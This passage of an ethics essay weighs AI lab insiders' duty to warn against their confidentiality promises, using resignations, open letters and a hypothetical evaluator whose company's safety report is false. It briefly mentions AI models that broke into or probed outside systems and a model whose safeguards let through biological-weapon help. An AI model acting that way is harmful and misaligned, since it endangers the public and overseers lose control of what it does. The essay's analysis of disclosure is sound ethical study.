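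The remark mainly served to end his part in the misleading impression that OpenAI's computing pledge had created. It did less to fulfill a duty to warn, because he described a neglected research problem rather than a specific danger that someone could prevent. He gave up a senior job but stayed in the field and had joined Anthropic by July 2026.

### The thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn*

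*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit terms, was one of the organisers.

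The letter disclosed almost nothing about any company's technology. It listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and noted that AI companies had already acknowledged them. It objected to secrecy itself and asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, explained what kind of information each principle covers.

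| Principle | What the company would commit to | What information it covers, according to Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No agreements against criticism over risks, and no threats to equity people have earned | Public facts and personal opinions |
| 2 | An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information about a risk |
| 3 | Freedom to raise concerns about risks with anyone, including the public | Confidential information about a risk, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
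| 4 | No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed | All confidential information about a risk |

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly met the first principle in 2024 by dropping non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements. The fourth principle would require much more, because it would sometimes protect a person who gives secrets to a newspaper.

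### When the letter accepts publishing secrets

The letter's fourth principle supports public disclosure of confidential information only under certain conditions. It says insiders should always avoid releasing such information unnecessarily. If their company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, meaning one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, they should use it first and may go public if it fails. If no adequate process exists, they should remain free to go directly to the public.

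Under this principle, a company can keep its secrets out of the newspapers by building a process that deserves its employees' trust, and until it does, it has a weak claim to their silence. On Owens's account of promising, a company that adopted the principle would release its staff in advance from part of their promise, on stated conditions. Employees of a company that hasn't adopted it have not been released, so they could not justify speaking simply by citing the letter. They may still be justified, but they would have to argue that the danger outweighs the promise.

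The bargain does not specify who decides that a process has failed. Saunders gave the example of an imaginary company that gives itself 30 days to answer anonymous reports. An employee, Eve, reports a concern, hears nothing for 30 days, and then talks to a journalist, sharing as few confidential details as possible. Saunders approved of this, but he disapproved of another version in which Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

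Real disputes are more likely to fall between these examples. Suppose the company tells Eve on the 29th day that it has considered her concern and will go ahead anyway. The company can argue that it gave her a fair hearing and never promised to agree with her, while Eve can argue that the danger is as great as it was before she reported it.

The independent organisation would let outside experts check Eve's evidence. If they tell her that she has misread it, she has good reason to doubt herself. If they agree with her and the company still refuses to act, her case for going public is much stronger because she is no longer relying on her own judgement alone. Saunders also suggested that such an organisation could announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. That would warn the public without anybody publishing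 a secret.

The third and fourth principles are not fully consistent. Saunders defined trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a company's systems work that could help another organisation replicate them. The evaluator's discovery that her company's safety report is false does not meet that definition, so on his reading of the third principle she could tell the public at once. But under the text of the fourth, people with confidential information about risks should begin with an adequate process if there is one. An insider who wanted to respect both principles would use the process first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

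The companies have not accepted the fourth principle, and it is not part of American law. California requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which meets only part of the second principle.

### How little the letter revealed

Platformer warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. According to Kokotajlo, some staff thought that Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4 to Bing before testing it properly. The company denied this at the time. Platformer's broader objection was that people who sign such letters don't connect their general worries to particular product decisions and have little to say about what safe development would involve.

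The letter also offered a possible explanation for its vagueness, that the signatories' agreements prevented them from saying more. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies could check it. People with alarming secrets would have written a vague letter, but people with strong opinions and no secrets might have written one too.

The criticism weakens the letter more as a warning than as a request. Readers in June 2024 learned of no new danger from it, so they could not have used it to protect anyone. But people can reasonably ask for protection when raising concerns without first proving that a danger exists, and the signatories were quite specific about the protections they wanted. If they had a duty to warn about a particular danger, the letter did not satisfy it, though it could help them do so later by making it safer to reveal what they knew.

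Signing seems to have carried a risk. The letter says some signatories feared retaliation, and six withheld their names, which suggests the fear was sincere. OpenAI responded that rigorous debate was crucial, said it was proud of its safety record, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees. The journalist at Platformer found the charges thin but thought AI staff should be able to talk openly about what they were seeing.

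### A warning that the companies endorsed

Two years later, far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that was much safer to sign. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. When the letter came out on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees had signed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By September, more than 1,300 had signed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

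The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. As Stan points out, the letter asks for steps to make sure that slowing down is possible later, not for anyone to slow down now. Its most revealing claim is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. An employee who announced this alone might have revealed her employer's private expectations, but she breaks no confidence by repeating it after her chief executive has agreed to publish it.

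Because of this, an outsider should be careful about what each signature shows. The value of a signature as evidence that somebody is worried depends on how much more likely worried people are to sign than unworried people:

odds after seeing the signature = odds before × (chance that a worried employee signs ÷ chance that an unworried employee signs)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that an employee is seriously worried, so the odds are 1 to 4. If people could lose their jobs for signing, perhaps 20% of worried employees and 1% of unworried ones would sign. A signature then multiplies the odds by 20, making them 20 to 4, a probability of 83%. If the chief executive has already signed and the company approves, perhaps 80% of worried employees and 40% of unworried ones would sign. A signature then only doubles the odds, making them 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

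These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be less dramatic. But they illustrate how each of 13 signatures on a letter that management dislikes can be stronger evidence than each of a thousand on a letter it likes. The personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are more informative than the signatures because they were optional. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for instance, went well beyond the agreed text and wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

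The leaders who signed know more than almost anyone else about what their companies expect to build, so the public should take them seriously when they say it may be dangerous. But they may also profit from the warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a criticism of a later essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead could gain from limits that stop its rivals from catching up. Calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, which may attract investors.

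The leaders can be self-interested and still sincere. According to the letter, every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Similarly, a factory owner who pollutes may honestly want a law against pollution, because if he cleaned up alone he would lose his customers to a dirtier factory.

The head of an AI company controls its tests, its safety reports and much of its pace, so warning the public and supporting a future law are only a small part of what he owes the public. He should at least reduce the risks he can and tell people what they are. In his comment on the letter, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, called for the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. The letter did not commit anyone to do this. On 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more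 powerful than any it had released, which was fully consistent with the letter its chief scientist had signed.

The letter was a good way for ordinary employees to support a policy at almost no personal risk, but it would not have fulfilled the evaluator's duty to warn. If she and her managers had both signed it, officials would have learned that employees and managers worried about the future of AI, but they would still have believed the false safety report.

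### Jacob Coxon's charge against both labs

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can improve itself.

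He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no other company would act responsibly. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not dismiss either company's safety work as fake, but complained that it could not withstand the pressure to compete.

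The next day he told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". The interview clarified and weakened his accusation against Anthropic, which was mainly a prediction based on the company's incentives and not a report of something it had done. He had been there for only four months, so the fact that he saw no misconduct is only weak evidence that there was none.

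Coxon gave up equity that could have been worth a lot of money. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and he left two months short of that. Nolan reported that the company was considering a share offering that could value it at close to $2 trillion. Coxon lost his equity under the ordinary terms of his job, whereas OpenAI staff who faced the old exit agreements were threatened with losing equity they had already earned. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry.

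He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, so a suspicious reader might say that he could now gain from hurting OpenAI's main rival. However, he criticised OpenAI just as publicly, and arguably more harshly, accusing its staff of failing to grasp the danger. Anyone trying to protect an OpenAI stake would have left that out. As another reason for suspicion, paddo mentions that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. The timing shows that he planned the announcement, but it has no bearing on whether what he wrote was true.

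### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Researchers who had resigned earlier with similar warnings attracted much less attention. By paddo's figures, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. paddo thinks the difference came from the replies, in which people still working at the labs said Coxon was right.

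Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at the company, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks also wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to align these systems.

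Hubinger's percentage is a personal estimate, not far from what other researchers have said. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan was more informative. Unlike Coxon, who had worked on making models more capable, he is responsible for the research that is supposed to make them safe, and an outsider could not easily have known how he thought that research was going.

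Hubinger's statement is close to the boundary between sharing a judgement and revealing a secret. paddo called it a disclosure because it came from Anthropic's alignment lead, while Stanciuc wrote that it was "not a leak". Both descriptions are reasonable, because Hubinger told the public something important about the state of Anthropic's research but revealed no method or result that a competitor could use.

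Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned in order to speak, and the accounts of their posts mention no punishment. When respected safety researchers stay at a company, outsiders may take their presence as a sign that the problem is under control. By speaking candidly, Hubinger and Marks made that conclusion harder to draw, so they did something to avoid complicity in misleading the public.

Being candid about the danger does not settle whether they are complicit in creating it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe should have a very good reason for working at a company that may contribute to it. Marks explained that companies keep building partly because they fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise get ahead. This is a better defence for an alignment researcher, whose discoveries could make AI safer whoever builds it, than for a pretraining researcher like Coxon,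 whose work speeds up the race.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts. In it he proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. The next day, paddo reports, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought that a private company should not be making such a decision. Amodei proposed coordination between companies and governments, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. paddo argues that the real disagreement was therefore about who should be in control, and that Amodei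 gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon.

That underrates the outside evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, they would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and report incidents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In the hypothetical case, outside evaluators could have compared the company's safety report with the test results, and the public would have depended less on one employee's willingness to risk her career. This works only if the evaluators are free to tell somebody outside the company when it ignores them.

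Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Altman soon promised to match Anthropic's commitment and that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that committed them to internal controls and external auditors. Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

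No one can say how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI's growing role in building better AI and to the attack on Hugging Face, both of which had worried people at the labs before Coxon resigned. In September, AI companies also disclosed several new incidents in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems. Coxon's posts probably made it easier for others to say what they already thought, but the same steps might have followed without them.

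On 9 November, Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that he worried about having had too little effect and said, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind." Doubting what his resignation had achieved is different from thinking he should have stayed.

Coxon also accused the labs of giving only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving in large numbers. The pause at OpenAI is evidence that they did more than talk. But if he was right about the motive, employees have more power than his remark about shouting into the wind implies, because a company that can ignore one resignation may still change its plans to prevent many. He nevertheless thought that protests aimed at companies were less effective than national political campaigns, and that governments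 would have to coordinate.

Some of his advice seems inconsistent with this. He told technically minded students that they had about a year left to contribute at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work. Someone can think both that a lab is reckless and that careful people can do some good there, but Coxon rejected that reasoning for himself, at least for someone whose job was to make models more capable.

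### Whether Coxon was a whistleblower

Coxon meets only part of the definition of whistleblowing, though Mills's headline and that of Kanchwala (2026), *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, both call him a whistleblower.

He was plainly an insider, and he spoke deliberately. The public could act on the problem, at least by pressuring governments. It is less clear whether he disclosed any non-public information. Everyone who followed the industry already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to build more capable AI, and both companies had acknowledged that it could be dangerous. People learned more about him than about the companies from his opinion that this was irresponsible.

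One of Coxon's claims comes closer. In a post that paddo quotes, he wrote that executives choose careful words for journalists but "express fear privately". If this is true, it is non-public information, and it suggests that the public has been getting a calmer picture than the executives believe, which could be a form of deception. But Coxon named no executive and described no conversation, so nobody could investigate the claim. It also fits some leaders poorly. Amodei, for example, had often written about serious risks before Coxon resigned.

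Jubb's definition covers anticipated as well as actual wrongdoing, so it can include Coxon's charge, which was mostly a prediction. But it also requires a disclosure, and Coxon came closest to disclosing something new with his claim about private fear. Bok's account includes him more easily, since he certainly sounded an alarm about what he saw as neglect.

He said that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, but readers who see him called a whistleblower will probably assume that he uncovered something the company was hiding. "Conscientious resigner" would be a clumsier description but a more accurate one, and it would not diminish what he gave up.

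### Judgements and secrets

In these cases, insiders mostly shared their judgements with the public and rarely revealed facts that their companies were keeping secret. The table lists the most specific thing each insider revealed about the inside of a company.

| Who spoke | Most specific fact about the inside of a company | Was it plausibly confidential? | Duty it could best satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
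| Leike | His team had struggled to get computing power | Yes, under a very broad agreement | To stop contributing to a misleading impression |
| *A Right to Warn* | Confidentiality agreements were keeping staff from speaking | Little, since the press had already covered OpenAI's terms | To make later warnings possible |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research | No, because their leaders signed | To tell the public about a general danger |
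| Coxon | Executives are more afraid in private than in public | Possibly | To warn of a general danger, and to stop contributing to it |
| Hubinger and Marks | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Probably not | To keep their presence from reassuring people falsely |

Insiders have an obvious reason to publish opinions rather than documents. Publishing an opinion usually breaks no contract, while an insider who publishes documents may lose her job and face a lawsuit. Platformer mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team and reportedly lost his job in April 2024 for leaking. Two months later he published a 165-page paper about the path to superintelligence and its dangers.

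It is less clear whether stating a judgement is enough to fulfil a duty to warn. Arguably it can be, because people often rely on an expert's conclusion without seeing her evidence. A structural engineer who tells tenants to leave a building has warned them, even if she doesn't share her calculations. Hubinger's statement is similar. Most people could not have assessed Anthropic's alignment research even if he had published all of it, but they can understand that the person in charge of it doesn't think it is on track.

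An insider may also have nothing more specific to disclose. Coxon was worried about where the race was leading, and the main evidence for that was already public. People can't have a duty to reveal secrets they don't know. If Coxon had felt obliged to reveal one, he might have exaggerated an ordinary disagreement at work or published technical details useful only to a competitor.

Tenants can leave a building when an engineer warns them it is unsafe, but the public can't leave a world with dangerous AI in it. People can press their governments to act, but officials need to know what to require of which company. They can't tell from a statement that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives whether to inspect a test environment, delay a release or ban a training method.

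General warnings are also easy to dismiss. Platformer predicted that readers would interpret *A Right to Warn* according to what they already thought about AI safety, because nothing in it could change the mind of someone who disagreed. The same is true of Coxon's posts. His supporters could point to what he gave up and his critics to his four months at Anthropic, but neither group could settle the matter with evidence. A warning that a safety report contains a false sentence is easier to check, because an official can compare the sentence with the test logs.

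A duty to warn is a duty to tell people something they don't know. By September 2026, several researchers had left AI labs with much the same message. Each new resignation may reach people who missed the others, as Coxon's clearly did. But later warnings that AI could be catastrophic add less than the first, unless the expert can say something that earlier ones could not.

Whether it is enough for an insider to publish only her judgement seems to depend on whether people would act differently if they knew the facts behind it. In Coxon's case they probably would not, since he said he had seen no compromise on safety, so his posts may well have discharged whatever duty to warn he had. People would clearly act differently if they knew what the evaluator knows. If she resigned and wrote only that AI companies were being reckless, officials would still believe that her company's model could not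 help anyone make a weapon.

An insider with specific knowledge can publish her judgement and, where the law allows, give the facts behind it to officials in confidence instead of leaking them to the public. The anonymous signatories of *A Right to Warn* could have done both, and perhaps some did.

The sources for the New York Times investigation into the Hugging Face incident shared specifics. Outsiders learned about a particular failure that somebody could correct, and they could ask OpenAI's executives why they had not listened. But according to Lau and colleagues, the report came out on 29 September, more than two months after the attack. The same facts would have been far more useful to a government security official in June.

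## Which duty prevails when they collide

Most insiders who spoke out between 2024 and 2026 largely kept their promises of confidentiality, so they didn't have to decide which duty came first. The evaluator might have to decide if her company's directors refuse to correct the false safety report and no law where she works permits her to tell officials about it. She would then either break a binding promise or leave the officials deceived about a danger. She could weigh the two duties in her case, rank them in advance, or make the promise more specific so that it no longer conflicts with speaking.

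### Weighing the duties

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross, he thought the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Telling an official would be prima facie wrong because it breaks the evaluator's promise, and prima facie right because it ends her part in a deception and protects people from a weapon. Since she would reveal very little and the danger is grave, Ross would probably have said she should tell the official.

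Ross (1930) would not have claimed certainty about which duty prevails. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, he wrote that someone whose duties conflict takes "a moral risk" whatever she does. He compared deciding between the duties to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others.

Many philosophers find this unsatisfying. Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is only "half a conception". Henry Richardson, quoted in Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), objected to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of weighing by intuition. If two testers know the same facts but one gives more weight to the promise of confidentiality, neither can prove the other wrong. Calling one duty stronger doesn't help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia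 of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* points out, that may only restate the conclusion that it prevails.

The evaluator can compare her case with clearer ones, though, which is better than relying on her feelings. Nearly everyone would agree that a tester should not break a promise of secrecy to correct a harmless spelling mistake, but should break it to stop an attack on a hospital tonight. The evaluator can ask which of these her own case resembles more, and why. She has to be careful, because the same fact can matter differently in different cases. For example, the fact that twenty colleagues know about the false report makes it less urgent for her to speak if several of them are about to disclose it, but not if each is waiting for someone else.

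### Ranking the duties

Under a strict ranking, an insider must fully satisfy the highest duty before considering any other. Furlan mentions the bioethicist Robert Veatch, who proposed ranking non-consequentialist principles above consequentialist ones. A simpler ranking puts negative duties, such as not deceiving people, above positive duties, such as helping them. Devine (1987), in *Acting and Refraining/Intention and Foresight*, called it commonplace that negative duties are stricter, so that killing is harder to justify than letting die. He added that the distinction needs a defence, particularly against people who see it as an excuse for the privileges of the wealthy and secure.

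It is hard to believe that this ranking holds however many people are in danger. It seems to require the evaluator's silence, because she can keep a secret by not acting, while warning people is a positive act. But even the right to life may give way when the stakes are high enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example that it is presumably wrong to kill an innocent person to save two strangers, but permissible to do so to save a billion people. A promise to an employer should give way at much lower stakes.

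The verdict changes if her silence counts as taking part in the deception. *A Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* describes the philosopher Philippa Foot's view that someone violates a negative right by starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events. The evaluator arguably sustains the deception while her tests remain in use as false evidence. If so, she has a negative duty not to break confidentiality and another not to sustain the deception, and a rule that puts negative duties above positive ones can't choose between them. Ross put both not deceiving people and keeping promises under fidelity, so someone who ranks the first above the second would have to defend that ranking separately.

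Strict rankings also cope badly with doubt. Suppose the duty not to accuse innocent people ranks above the duty to warn. The evaluator can't be certain that her managers understood her results, so she could never accuse them. A more practical rule would let her accuse anyone whose chance of being innocent is below, for example, 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two objections to such thresholds: the number seems arbitrary, and small risks add up. If each of two managers independently has an 8% chance of being innocent, she may accuse either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is:

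1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.154, or about 15%

So she may not accuse both in a single letter, although the rule seems to let her accuse each in a separate letter. She can avoid the problem by reporting only that the claim is false and letting investigators find out who knew it was.

### Specifying the promise

Richardson's alternative was to make general principles more specific until they no longer conflict. In one of Furlan's examples, the principle of respecting patients' autonomy becomes a duty to follow the advance instructions patients gave before they lost competence. The evaluator could similarly read her promise as a duty to keep the company's secrets, except from officials who are relying on a safety claim she knows is false. She could then tell them without breaking her promise.

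Ross sometimes reasoned this way. One of his critics, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, imagined a man who promises to replace a string on a friend's violin. Before he does, the friend falls ill and can never play again. The man no longer seems to have a duty to replace the string, and Ross explained this by calling for "some common sense in the interpretation of the promise". Both people had assumed the friend would still be able to play.

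The evaluator's reading is harder to justify. Richardson required that whatever satisfies the specific rule also satisfy the original one, and he did not count simply adding an exception as specification. Her agreement covers all non-public information, so telling officials would satisfy her version of the rule but break the original. She would do better to specify the general duty to keep agreements as a duty to keep them on the terms both sides could reasonably have had in mind. She would then have to ask again what the promise was for.

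The company could also specify her duty to warn, proposing that people must warn others of serious danger except by revealing what they have promised to keep secret. This would remove the conflict just as well, but it would require her silence. To choose between the two versions, she needs a reason to think that the danger matters more than the promise, or the reverse. Furlan makes the general objection that specification seems to depend on an earlier decision about which principle has priority.

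Specification is most useful before a conflict arises. If a company and its staff write an exception for reporting false safety claims into the confidentiality agreement, nobody has to guess later what the promise meant. If they haven't, the evaluator has to weigh her duty of confidentiality against her duty to warn. She should weigh the specific disclosure she is considering, since telling one official one fact breaks much less of her promise than publishing her logs.

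### Delmas's conditions in a private lab

Delmas proposed three conditions under which leaking government secrets may be justified. She did not regard them as strictly necessary or sufficient, but as constraints that apply when other things are equal. Adapted to an AI company, they would be:

- **Subject:** the information shows that the company is seriously deceiving or endangering people outside it.
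- **Act:** the insider has tried the lawful routes, unless she has reason to think they would be useless.
- **Harm:** she takes serious precautions, including choosing the recipient carefully and removing whatever the recipient doesn't need.

Delmas thought that government leakers wrongly disregard a division of power that citizens have settled democratically. Leaking from a private company involves no equivalent wrong, so the case against an evaluator's disclosure has to rest mainly on her promise of confidentiality and the harm she might do.

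This makes disclosure easier to justify in one way but harder in another. Citizens are entitled to debate what their government does in their name, so Delmas's subject condition also covers secret policies that involve no clear wrongdoing. One of her examples is the US government's count of deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Counting the deaths was not wrong in itself, but officials had denied having a count. The public has no similar claim to know all of a private company's plans, such as next year's product strategy. It does have a claim to know about serious risks that the company imposes on the public and about false statements that the public relies on.

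The act condition applies well to the evaluator's case. Delmas excused Edward Snowden for not complaining internally first, because four people at the National Security Agency had already tried lawful routes and suffered for it. The evaluator could likewise rely on her colleagues' experience. But unlike Snowden, she can report to an outside body, since a regulator is independent of her company in a way that no US agency is of the US government. She should normally prefer a regulator to a newspaper, even if the law doesn't protect her report.

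The harm condition should be stricter for an AI lab. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, gave more than 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks, which put them online unedited. Delmas thought this carelessness may have weakened the justification for the leak but had not necessarily defeated it, because the public learned so much. The evaluator could not use that defence if she published working weapon instructions. Delmas recommended working with journalists who edit the material. Journalists can remove a spy's name, but they may not recognise the line in a test log that a weapon maker needs. The evaluator should therefore remove the dangerous parts before a journalist sees anything.

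### Four versions of the evaluator's case

The evaluator's case involves both a deception and a danger. Considering each separately shows how much it contributes to her duty. In each version below, she has already asked the company to act, and it has refused.

| Version | What she knows | Least revealing act that would meet her duty | What should stay secret even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception without danger | The report describes 5,000 attempts to get weapon instructions. Testers made 500, but later tests showed that the model can't help. | Tell the officials who rely on the report that the number is wrong | How the tests worked and everything else about the model |
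| Danger without deception | The model gives usable help with a biological weapon. The company has published nothing about this. | Tell officials who can act that the model gives such help | The requests that got past its safeguards, its answers, and the company's training methods |
| Both | The model gives such help, and the report denies it. | Tell the officials who rely on the report that the denial is false | The same |
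| Neither | The company openly plans to release models faster than she thinks wise. | Object internally; she may also publish her opinion | All non-public information |

**Deception without danger.** Here the evaluator has a duty to correct the number because the company is using her work to mislead people. An uninvolved colleague, such as an accountant who happened to notice the error, would have little reason to break a promise over it. Even the evaluator should keep her promise if the number makes no difference to anyone's decisions. But if officials are about to buy the model because they think it has had ten times as much testing as it has, she should tell them, though she has no reason to tell the newspapers.

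**Danger without deception.** An uninvolved colleague's duty to warn could now be nearly as strong as the evaluator's, because it depends on the danger, not on who ran the tests. Secrecy also matters more, because even a public statement with no technical details would tell criminals which model to try. She should therefore go only to officials at first. She should go public only if they fail to act and she has good reason to think publicity would get the model withdrawn before many people could misuse it.

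She could fulfil both duties with one sentence to the right official, and the deception makes her case stronger than either duty alone would. If the company had published nothing, it could say that its managers had weighed the risk and disagreed with her. It can't easily say this after telling officials that the risk did not exist. If officials ignore her, she could say publicly that the claim about biological weapons is false, taking the same care not to alert criminals. She would still have no reason to publish her logs.

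The promise of confidentiality prevails when an insider thinks the company's strategy is foolish but knows of neither a false statement nor a specific danger that outsiders are unaware of. Someone who shares Coxon's view of the AI race would reply that the strategy itself is the danger. That may be true, but people can already judge an openly announced strategy, and she can criticise it without revealing internal plans. Her position would change if she found that executives privately thought a catastrophe far more likely than they told the public. That would be a deception about a danger, and she could report the discrepancy to officials without handing over every document that discusses strategy.

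### Uncertainty about morality itself

The evaluator may also be unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral uncertainty*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a diner who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. He is 55% confident that the welfare of animals doesn't matter morally, and 45% confident that it does and that eating the foie gras would be deeply wrong. If he follows only the view he finds more likely, either dish is fine, but the risotto seems clearly better.

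80,000 Hours concludes that people should probably avoid an act that one plausible perspective condemns as extremely wrong, even if other perspectives permit it. So even people who find consequentialism the most plausible theory should avoid serious violations of rights. This advice could matter to insiders who fear an AI catastrophe, because they may be tempted to think that preventing it justifies almost anything. If they saw even a small chance that non-consequentialism is true, they would then have a reason not to lie or break promises.

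This is a good argument against lying to officials, because hardly any plausible view would require the evaluator to do so. It is a much weaker argument for keeping information confidential. On some non-consequentialist views, it is wrong for her to break her promise, but on others it is wrong for her to stay silent while her work deceives people or while people are in danger. If either choice may be extremely wrong, she can't use a rule against doing anything extremely wrong to decide between them.

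A numerical example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose she is considering whether to give officials her full test logs. She has 80% credence in consequentialism and thinks that, on that theory, disclosure is better than silence by 10 units. She puts the other 20% in views that centre on the promise, on which disclosure is worse by 100 units. The expected advantage of disclosure is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

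She should keep silent, although she thinks that disclosure is probably right. Now suppose that part of the 20%, which we can call *d*, belongs to views that require disclosure. On these views, disclosure is better than silence by 100 units. The sum becomes:

0.8 × 10 − (0.2 − *d*) × 100 + *d* × 100 = 200*d* − 12

This is positive if *d* is more than 0.06, so she should disclose if more than 6 of the 20 percentage points go to views that require disclosure. If the points are split evenly, the two kinds of non-consequentialist view cancel out and disclosure is ahead by 8.

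The same credence can also outweigh a consequentialist argument for silence. Suppose she thinks she would do more good by keeping her job, so consequentialism favours silence by 10 units. The first term becomes −8, and disclosure wins if *d* is more than 0.14.

These calculations rest on four assumptions:

- She should choose the option with the highest expected moral value, counting each theory in proportion to her credence in it.
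- A unit means the same thing on every theory.
- No theory treats its duty as absolute.
- She is sure enough of the facts that only her moral uncertainty matters.

The second assumption is the most controversial. One way to defend it is to find something that all the theories value equally. If they agree about how good it is to prevent a serious injury, she can let one unit stand for one injury prevented. The 100 units then mean that, on the promise-centred views, disclosure would be as good as silence only if it prevented 100 more injuries than it actually would. The encyclopedia entry on moral uncertainty calls this the "common ground" approach, and warns that it offers no obvious way to compare a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one.

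If a theory treated its duty as absolute, the number for that duty would in effect be infinite, and even a tiny credence in the theory would outweigh everything else. If the insider also had a tiny credence in an absolute duty on the other side, the calculation would give no answer.

Some philosophers reject this approach, including Harman (2015), who named it "Uncertaintism" in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it would imply that ignorance of basic moral principles excuses wrongdoing, which she denies. On her view, if silence is wrong, the evaluator's credence in theories that permit it does not make it right. That may be so, but the evaluator still has to decide without knowing which theory is true.

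The calculation is a clearer guide to how she should disclose. Suppose she tells officials only that the claim is false, and they can get the evidence from the company themselves. On the consequentialist theory, the benefit might still be 10 units, while on the promise-centred views, this smaller breach might be only 10 units worse than silence instead of 100. Even if *d* is zero, the result is now 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If she is unsure how much her promise matters, she has a good reason to break as little of it as she can.

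### Guarding against excuses

One objection is that an insider could use any of these methods to justify whatever she already wants to do. She can give the promise less weight when she weighs the duties, or write a convenient exception when she specifies them. In the numerical example, raising *d* from 5% to 7% reverses the answer, and nobody can measure moral credences that precisely.

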